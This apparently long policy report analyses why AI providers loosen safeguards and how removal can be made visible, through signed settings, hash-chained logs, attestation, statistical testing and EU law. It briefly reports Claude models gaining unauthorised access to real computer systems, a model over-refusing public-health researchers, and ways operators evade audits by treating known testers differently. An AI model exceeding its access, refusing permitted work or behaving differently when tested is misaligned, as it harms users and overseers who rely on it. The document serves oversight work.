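G is the operator's gain from removing the limit, p is the chance that someone detects the removal, and L is the penalty if they do. H is the total harm the operator expects the removal to cause, and s is the share of that harm that the operator bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

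Suppose a company would earn $2 million by removing a safeguard and would pay a $15 million penalty if caught. The expected harm is $50 million, of which the company would bear 1%, or $0.5 million. If p is the chance of detection, removal is profitable when 2 > 15p + 0.5 (in millions of dollars), so only a chance above 10% would deter the company. If the company puts the chance at 5%, it expects to gain $0.75 million, while other people bear $49.5 million of expected harm.

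Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of detection at which removal stops paying:

p* = (G − sH) / L.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection at which removal stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The gain rises from $2 million to $3 million | 17% |
| The gain rises to $16 million | Removal pays even if detection is certain |
| The company bears 3% of the harm | 3% |
| The company bears 4% of the harm | Removal never pays |
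| The penalty doubles to $30 million | 5% |

Competition raises G, because a company loses customers over a limit only if its competitors don't impose the same one. Suppose two companies sell similar models, and each puts the chance of detection at 12% and so expects removing its safeguard to cost $2.3 million. The first to remove it would gain only $2 million, so neither wants to go first. But if one removes its safeguard anyway, perhaps because it judges the risk differently, the other may start to lose $3 million of business, which it can win back by removing its own. The two companies then share the market much as before, but neither has the safeguard.

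An operator bears a smaller share of the loss when its agent harms outsiders. If an agent without a spending limit runs up a huge computing bill, the company running it pays, but if the agent breaks into someone else's network, the victims bear most of the loss unless they can trace the attack and sue.

The model leaves out a good deal. Many removals are lawful and public, so the operator faces no penalty and only sH restrains it. H is the operator's own estimate, and a company that wants to remove a limit has a reason to underestimate it. People who run companies also act on their convictions, sometimes at considerable loss to themselves.

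### Claude Code's changing limits

Many subscribers pay a fixed monthly price to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a few users were very costly to support, including one who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic also reduced Pro and Max subscribers' allowances at peak hours.

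Anthropic began to loosen these limits in May 2026. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it announced that it was doubling Claude Code's five-hour allowance on its paid plans, ending the peak-hour reduction and raising API limits for its Opus models. It attributed the increases to new computing capacity, including a SpaceX data centre that would provide over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month.

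That announcement left the weekly limit unchanged, so subscribers could work faster but could not do more in a week. If a weekly allowance had equaled ten full five-hour allowances, it now equaled five. Anthropic then raised the weekly limit by 50% from 13 May, or to seven and a half five-hour allowances in this example. It presented the increase as a temporary promotion and extended it several times. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, the final extension ran to 31 August, after which the weekly limits would return to their standard levels at the same subscription price.

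Competition may have played a part too. OpenAI stopped limiting text messages on ChatGPT's free plan in August, and it gives a saved reset to some users who reach a limit. A "promotion" is an ordinary way to attract and keep customers. But Anthropic gave capacity as its reason for the May increases, and it is unclear from the timing alone how much rivals influenced the company.

The model fits these caps well. Anthropic pays for the computing that heavy users consume and loses customers if the service slows down, so it bears most of the harm from setting a cap too high. It therefore has good reason, even without the threat of a regulator's penalty, to tighten the caps when computing is scarce and loosen them when it has more.

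Buying more chips doesn't make it safer to raise a cap that protects outsiders. The provider has to estimate what harm someone could do with the allowance before anyone noticed. If a provider relies on a capacity cap to slow down misuse, it may remove that protection when a new data centre opens, without anyone deciding to accept more risk. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical scenario, in which a higher hourly prompt limit makes harmful agents practical.

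Anthropic's API limits show how large the change can be. Under the lowest tier's limit in May, an abusive account that lasted two hours could send at most 3.6 million input tokens. Under the Start tier's later limit for Opus 5.5, the same account could send 242 million if its spending cap allowed. To keep the maximum at 3.6 million, Anthropic would have to ban the account within about 50 seconds. Anthropic doesn't rely only on these caps, but anyone who counts a capacity cap as a safeguard should expect it to rise.

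### The defence department and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the government could use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI choose and attack targets without a human decision.

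These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The department could probably have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out. Instead, it demanded that Anthropic remove them, which suggests that it took the contract seriously or did not want a supplier to set such terms.

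| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department tells Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agrees to drop most restrictions but keeps two |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term for all the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
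| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation before it there |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the department by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

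A supply chain designation lets the department exclude a company's products from its systems and from the work contractors do for the department. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also raised the opposite option of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law was not written with AI surveillance capabilities in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

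The department argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military action. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the department feared lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The department's evidence included an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

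Both arguments have some force. Voters can hold a government responsible for how it fights, but they can't vote out a supplier's management. But a supplier often knows more about how its product fails, and buyers of other dangerous equipment accept safety limits on its use. The surveillance restriction is harder to defend as a purely technical judgement, since Anthropic also wanted to prevent uses that might be legal but that it thought the law should forbid.

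The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, so it ruled on the penalties and did not have to decide which side was right about the restrictions. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic, telling it "we are very close here", even though it supposedly considered the company a saboteur.

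The appeals court considered a second law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate how a product works, whatever their motives. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

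Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation.

The two rulings leave one designation in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California court's injunction still blocks the first designation, but the department can use the second to exclude Claude from its contracts. Contractors must remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

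Anthropic's rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. The company argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

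In the model's terms, the department greatly increased what Anthropic would gain by removing its limits. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars might be cancelled. Anthropic kept the limits anyway. Perhaps it valued its reputation with other customers and its staff more than these contracts, or perhaps its managers were not simply trying to maximise profit.

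The department could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the replacement was nearly complete for classified work. But other suppliers, including OpenAI, also set limits. OpenAI's contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to principles it published in July, which are quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits resemble the terms that Anthropic lost its contracts over. How similar they are in practice depends on the exact wording and on who decides whether a use breaks them.

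### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic removed a limit on itself from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to handle dangerous capabilities in its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 removed that commitment.

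Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. In effect, this means a company should consider the additional harm from its own decision rather than H. If competitors will build equally dangerous systems anyway, a pause by Anthropic may prevent very little harm.

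The argument is reasonable for one company but troubling when every company uses it. Suppose five developers can each build the same dangerous system, and the expected harm is $50 million if any of them does and zero otherwise. Each expects the other four to go ahead, so each concludes that its own decision adds no harm. All five then build it, and the expected harm is $50 million, even though each reasoned correctly given what it expected of the others.

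Critics also disputed what Anthropic had originally promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. In the discussion of the post, one participant quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that developers would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards ready. They thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

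The critics have the stronger argument here. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, which is when the policy's exception, if it had one, would apply. The episode also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary limit with few consequences. Anthropic published the change itself, so it was certain to be noticed, but the main penalty was criticism.

Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* noted that Anthropic had relaxed some safeguards to stay competitive at about the same time as it refused to loosen its military limits. It advised business customers to watch how AI suppliers behave under pressure.

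### Why some limits should go

An operator that loosens a limit may be correcting a mistake. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. The refusals were false positives, since studying diseases is the agency's job. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for that work, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

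The refusals still hurt Anthropic later. The appeals court accepted that Claude might prove unreliable, partly because of evidence that it had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently in the same episode. This excessive caution had given the department an argument for excluding the company altogether.

Under the incentive model, a company can have the same incentive to make a correction like this as to remove a limit recklessly. In the first example, the company bore 1% of $50 million in expected harm. Suppose instead that removing the limit would cause only $1 million in harm and the company would bear half. Its share is $0.5 million in both cases, so it faces the same decision. Yet the first removal is very harmful overall, while the second produces a $2 million gain and $1 million in harm, before counting any benefit to users. A penalty large enough to deter the first would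 also deter the second.

Whoever imposes penalties therefore has to judge whether a limit was worth keeping. Anthropic was probably justified, for most users, in correcting its biology classifier by retraining it in August, and critics of its hidden limits on AI research had good reasons to object to the secrecy. In both cases, though, outsiders depended on Anthropic to tell them what had changed.

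### When keeping or tightening a limit pays

Liability raises the share of harm that a company bears. Character.AI was facing lawsuits from families when it ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, giving up a popular feature. The lawsuits probably influenced that decision, though the company may also have expected new laws or wanted to protect its users.

Business customers may also want limits to protect themselves. A bank that uses an AI agent may lose money or break the law if the agent acts outside its instructions, so it may prefer a supplier with stricter controls. Forrester advises such customers to seek contracts that define who is liable for an agent's autonomous actions. Such terms make the supplier bear more of the cost when it loosens a limit too far.

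Reputation can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepts that competition creates a race to the bottom but says a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, and his account doesn't show how often the effect outweighs commercial pressure.

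On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could lose much of any lead in that time.

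Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also delayed the general release of new frontier models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the delay applies to some of its models and lasts until the company has better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Anthropic was also moving well over 100 people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring.

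Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company listed on the stock market. Investors may have welcomed the extra caution or reacted to something else, so a single day's trading is weak evidence that restraint benefits a company financially.

The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. But Anthropic can end the delay whenever it is satisfied with its own progress. Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

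He also wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's voluntary experiment uses a 14-day wait. The difference is consistent with the incentive model, because a long wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to wait too.

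## Making removal hard and visible

Anthropic can end its training delay whenever it likes, because nobody else controls any part of that limit. A limit is harder to remove if the party it binds cannot change it alone. Providers already limit customers this way by keeping quotas on their own servers, and a careful operator keeps an AI agent's budget on a machine the agent can't edit. Limiting the provider this way is much harder, because the provider runs the servers, trains the classifiers and keeps the logs.

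A provider can still divide control of a limit among its staff or share it with outsiders. If the provider keeps full control, outsiders can try to make any removal of the limit visible. This reduces what a company can gain by removing a limit secretly, but it does not deter one that is willing to announce the removal.

### Approving a change

The simplest internal control is to require two people for each change. One engineer proposes a change, such as raising a classifier's threshold, and the software applies it only after a second person approves. This guards against a careless or dishonest engineer, and against a thief who has taken over one employee's account. If a thief had an independent 1% chance of taking over each of two accounts, the chance of getting both would be 0.01%.

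Two-person approval gives much less protection against the company's own management. Two engineers who report to the same manager may both approve whatever the manager wants. A second approver from a different part of the company helps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances, with an advisory group and a board committee above it. But a board committee is still part of the company, so only an outside approver, such as a regulator, could block a change that the whole company wanted.

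Signed settings let the servers enforce these approvals. Each approver signs the limits file with a secret key, and the servers reject any file that lacks the required signatures. Someone who breaks into a server then can't quietly edit the file. The signatures should also cover a version number, so that the servers reject an old file with looser limits.

A signed threshold offers little protection if someone can replace the classifier that uses it. A retraining like that of Anthropic's biology classifier in August can leave the threshold unchanged. The signed file should therefore identify the exact classifier and model by their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Maintainers could still alter the software that checks the signatures unless something else protects it, such as a tamper-resistant chip.

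Sometimes a limit has to come off quickly, for example when a faulty classifier blocks a hospital's requests at night. An emergency override could let one person lift the limit for four hours, after which the servers would restore it automatically. Without an expiry, if nobody noticed for 30 days, the limit would be off for 180 times as long. Expiry would also have helped when Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without its mining limiter. If test drivers had stopped working after a few weeks, the release would have done less damage.

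An override that expires after four hours can still allow harm during that time. People may also renew it repeatedly until it is permanent in practice, so renewals should require a second approver.

### Logs that show alterations

Someone who removes a limit may also want to remove the record of doing so. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

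where eₙ is the text of entry n, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting hash. Suppose that entry 400 of a 1,000-entry log records that an engineer switched off a classifier. If someone rewrites that entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 401.

The operator could repair the mismatch by recalculating every later hash, which would take a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore exposes tampering by the operator only if someone else has a copy of a later hash. If the operator sends its newest hash to an auditor every midnight, it can still rewrite entries made since the last midnight, but the auditor can detect any change to earlier ones. The hash does not reveal the entries' contents, so the operator can send it without disclosing confidential information.

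A hash chain can't reveal a change that nobody logged. Engineers can reduce this problem by making servers accept only settings that are already in the log.

### Attesting what is running

Logs record what the operator's staff did, but customers usually can't see them. Attestation could let customers check what is running when they use the service:

1. A protected part of the hardware calculates hashes of the software, the model's weights, the classifiers and their settings.
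2. The hardware signs these hashes with a secret key.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts its requests so that only the attested machine can read them.

Without the last step, an operator could show its customers an attested machine and process their requests on a different one.

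Attestation can reveal a swapped model or a missing classifier if the hardware measures both, but not whether an approved classifier works well. After the August retraining, it would have shown customers that the biology classifier had changed, but somebody would still have had to test whether the new one was more permissive.

The technology is ahead of its use in AI services. Google and Amazon offer isolated computing environments, and Nvidia supports them on its H100 and B200 chips. But Ansari found that none of the four providers he examined offered attestation through its model API in May 2026. He classed such attestation as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away.

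Two stronger forms of proof are further off. A certificate attached to each answer could tie it to a particular input, model and machine, but nobody has put such a system into production. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a stated model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Producing these proofs for the largest models costs far too much to be commercially practical.

Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Google also signs its models' requests to use outside tools. These signatures let the provider check that the material is genuine when a customer's software sends it back, but they don't let outsiders check the provider.

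OpenAI has since begun testing attestation for a different purpose. On 25 November 2026 it announced a trial of Private Inference, which aims to prevent OpenAI from reading customers' data while its models process it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data stay encrypted inside "attested confidential environments" on isolated hardware. The same technology could show customers which classifiers are running, but only if OpenAI includes the classifiers in the attestation and gives customers approved hashes to compare.

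### Testing from outside

Outside auditors can also test the service directly by sending requests that a limiter should catch and recording the results. The requests need to look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts, because an operator could keep the limit in place only for known testers, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test.

Each ordinary-looking request may have only a small chance of exposing a removed limit. If that chance is q, then n independent tests will expose the removal with probability

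1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 5% and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. In the earlier example, a company stood to earn $2 million by removing a safeguard, but removal became unprofitable once the chance of detection passed 10%. Three such tests would be enough, since they would raise the chance to 14%.

But tests are often not independent. Sixty versions of one question may all miss the removal for the same reason, and an auditor using their own account won't detect that the operator has loosened a limit only for certain customers. If the operator removes the limit for a random tenth of requests, q falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the auditor needs about 600 tests for the same 95% chance of detection.

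A test can also raise a false alarm. If a working limiter misses 2% of test requests, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 60 will get through. The auditor therefore has to compare the number that get through with the number in an earlier round of tests. For this limiter, one request getting through is unremarkable, but 12 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

Researchers have developed similar tests to detect whether a provider has swapped the model behind its API, for instance for a compressed version that costs less to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers differed statistically. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test would typically detect an altered model about 77% of the time (its median power). Of 31 commercial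 services running Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's released weights.

Compression or a software fault could also cause such a difference, so it doesn't prove that a provider has deceived anyone. The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. With a closed model, they can save answers now and compare them with later ones. This comparison may show that the model has changed, but not whether a limit was removed.

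Providers that want to hide a swap are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests using only the text of answers struggled to detect subtle changes, or providers that swapped the model for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to each token worked better, but many APIs do not reveal them. The paper suggested secure hardware as a possible solution, which would rely on attestation instead of statistics.

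### Who can defeat these measures

Ansari's survey gives the broadest comparison of how well governance mechanisms resist different adversaries. Of his twenty mechanisms, fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses. He judged two others near-term, two in need of more research, and one speculative.

Rating each one against his twelve kinds of adversary produced 240 ratings. The totals below follow from the figures in his paper and combine the three levels of capability for each role:

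| Adversary | Adequate | Partial or inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 14 | 45 |
| Deployer | 11 | 49 | 0 |
| User | 22 | 26 | 12 |
| Fine-tuner | 4 | 27 | 29 |

The mechanisms work best against users, whom they were mostly designed to control. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against the least capable users, six against the middle group, and three against the most capable.

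As deployers become more capable, the number of mechanisms that Ansari rated adequate falls from nine to two to zero. The most capable deployer is a state, which can run models on its own computers, beyond a commercial provider's meters and filters. Against a state, he rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partial: hardware attestation, signatures on reasoning and tool requests, and rate limits. He rated only attestation and signatures adequate against a mid-level deployer, because a deployer can't easily forge them.

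Most of the developer ratings are "not applicable" because the mechanisms govern a model in use, while Ansari's developer acts during training. A company that both trains and runs a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, can also act as a deployer.

Ansari rated reports of capability tests as adequate against fine-tuners at all three levels, because new tests should show that a model has changed. But he doubts those ratings, since a skilled fine-tuner could avoid the tests or submit another model's results.

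When Ansari was unsure which of two ratings to give, he chose the less favourable one. But he rated partly developed mechanisms as if they were already on the market, and where providers offered different versions, he usually rated the strongest. His results are therefore closer to the protection a regulator could achieve by requiring the best available version than to the protection customers have now.

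The ratings also depend largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven mechanisms and disagreed with Ansari on two, rating both one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. Seven mechanisms are too few to give either figure much weight, and the reported check covered only their readiness, not the 240 adversary ratings. Another rater might well change many individual ratings, but the weakness against state-level deployers is less likely to disappear, because it follows from who controls the computers.

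### Monitoring customers without reading their data

Better monitoring can conflict with customers' privacy. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, which means the provider discards their prompts and answers after processing them. The provider then can't check past sessions for an attack that was spread over many of them.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Mythos and Fable models addressed this problem, but Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company as saying the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an alternative and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up stored data that its announcement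 described as necessary for effective detection.

The public beta opened on 23 November. The 30-day rule still applies, but customers now store the conversations themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that when the monitoring software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case gives the type of harm and the IDs of the flagged conversations. The customer's security staff look up those conversations and report back to Anthropic.

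OpenAI's comparable product is Private Safety Processing, which it described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The two differ mainly in where customers can store their data and how far the rollout has come:

| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's cloud account | The customer's systems, or a planned option in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
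| What the provider receives | An alert and other metadata | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who reviews the content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it with OpenAI |
| Rollout by late November 2026 | Public beta for eligible organisations | Gradual rollout since September |

The September start date comes from *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI's system is for eligible business and API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI promises that nobody at the company will see the content, but it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review because US law requires it to report such material.

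Anthropic's beta works through its own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft support still to come. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring. This partly follows the design rule because the customer does not run the monitoring software.

However, the customer controls the evidence. In August, before Anthropic announced its system, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quoted Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider the alert. Anthropic has since moved close to OpenAI's position.

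Customer control works well if someone steals a customer's API key or an agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to find out what happened. If the customer is misusing the system, it could withhold the flagged conversations or report a real attack as a false alarm. Since it controls the keys and access rules, it could probably also delete records or cut off the monitoring software's access.

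The provider can still suspend the account, but it may have to decide from the alert alone, which could be a false positive. A hash-chained log could help with disputes. The customer would send the provider a daily hash of its stored conversations, which would not reveal their contents. If the customer later produced the conversations, the provider could check that nobody had altered them after the hash was sent. This would not force the customer to produce them.

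The length of the monitoring period also matters, because the software could miss activity spread over a longer time. Anthropic says it analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that the company had not disclosed how long the window was.

Both products monitor customers but do little to expose a provider that loosens its own limits. Anthropic's system does leave customers with 30 days of their own conversations, which they could check for changes in how the model responds.

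### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but answers to another organisation. Unlike an outside tester, the evaluator could examine safeguards that the public can't see, without customers' data leaving the company. To notice that the company had removed a limit, the evaluator would need to see the current settings, the log of changes and the classifiers' scores. The evaluator would also need to be able to report problems without the company's permission.

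Anthropic has given outside government testers some of this access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They received:

- early versions of its classifiers, before release
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded
- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content they should block
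- direct access to the classifiers' scores.

The scores can help explain why a request that used to be blocked now gets through, which the model's answers alone can't do. Suppose a classifier gives a test request a score of 0.7 in June and blocks it. If the same request gets through in August with the same score, the company has probably raised the threshold. If the score has fallen to 0.4, the company has probably changed the classifier.

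Anthropic's testers found weaknesses before and after release, and the company says it used their findings to strengthen its safeguards. But the arrangement was voluntary, so the company could narrow or end it. Testing an early version also doesn't show what is running months later. An evaluator who stays inside the company could keep checking, but might become reluctant to criticise the people who provide access.

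An independent review after an incident is another option. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Reviewers can explain how a safeguard failed, but they usually start after the harm has occurred and depend on records the company kept.

Embedded evaluators would be more useful if combined with attestation. An evaluator could test one version of a classifier and publish its hash, and customers' software could then check that the provider was still running that version.

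## Laws, contracts and government orders

An evaluator can report that a company has removed a limit, but only a law, a contract or a government order can make the company restore it or pay a penalty. The European Union's AI Act requires certain safeguards, so removing a limit can break the law if the system then falls short of a requirement. The Act's provisions on oversight, robustness and modification do not forbid the removal in itself. US state laws rely mostly on disclosure.

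### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and the safety components of medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name.

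The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The article uses "override" to mean overruling the AI, not lifting a limit on it. A provider would probably not breach Article 14 by raising a usage cap, though it probably would by removing the stop button.

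When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance (text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX). This covers bypasses by outsiders but not overrides by the operator. The article also requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the matching provision for general-purpose models.

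### When the person who changes a system becomes its provider

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a customer who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. For example, if an employer buys software that ranks job applicants and its technicians remove the requirement that a manager decide each rejection, that change would probably be substantial.

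A customer can also become a provider by putting their own name on a high-risk system, or by using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening applicants with a general chatbot.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system does not have to give this help.

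It is still hard to predict which changes will count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this.

### The one-third test for models

Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its trained refusals without building a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model. The European Commission has therefore issued guidelines under which it treats the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

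According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who doesn't know that figure uses as a substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the most advanced ones) and a third of 10²³ for others.

Removing a limiter usually takes far less computing than this. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned models on 305 million tokens, after their original training on 550 billion. Each token took about the same amount of computing in both, so the attack used roughly 0.06% of the original training compute and would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach one-third.

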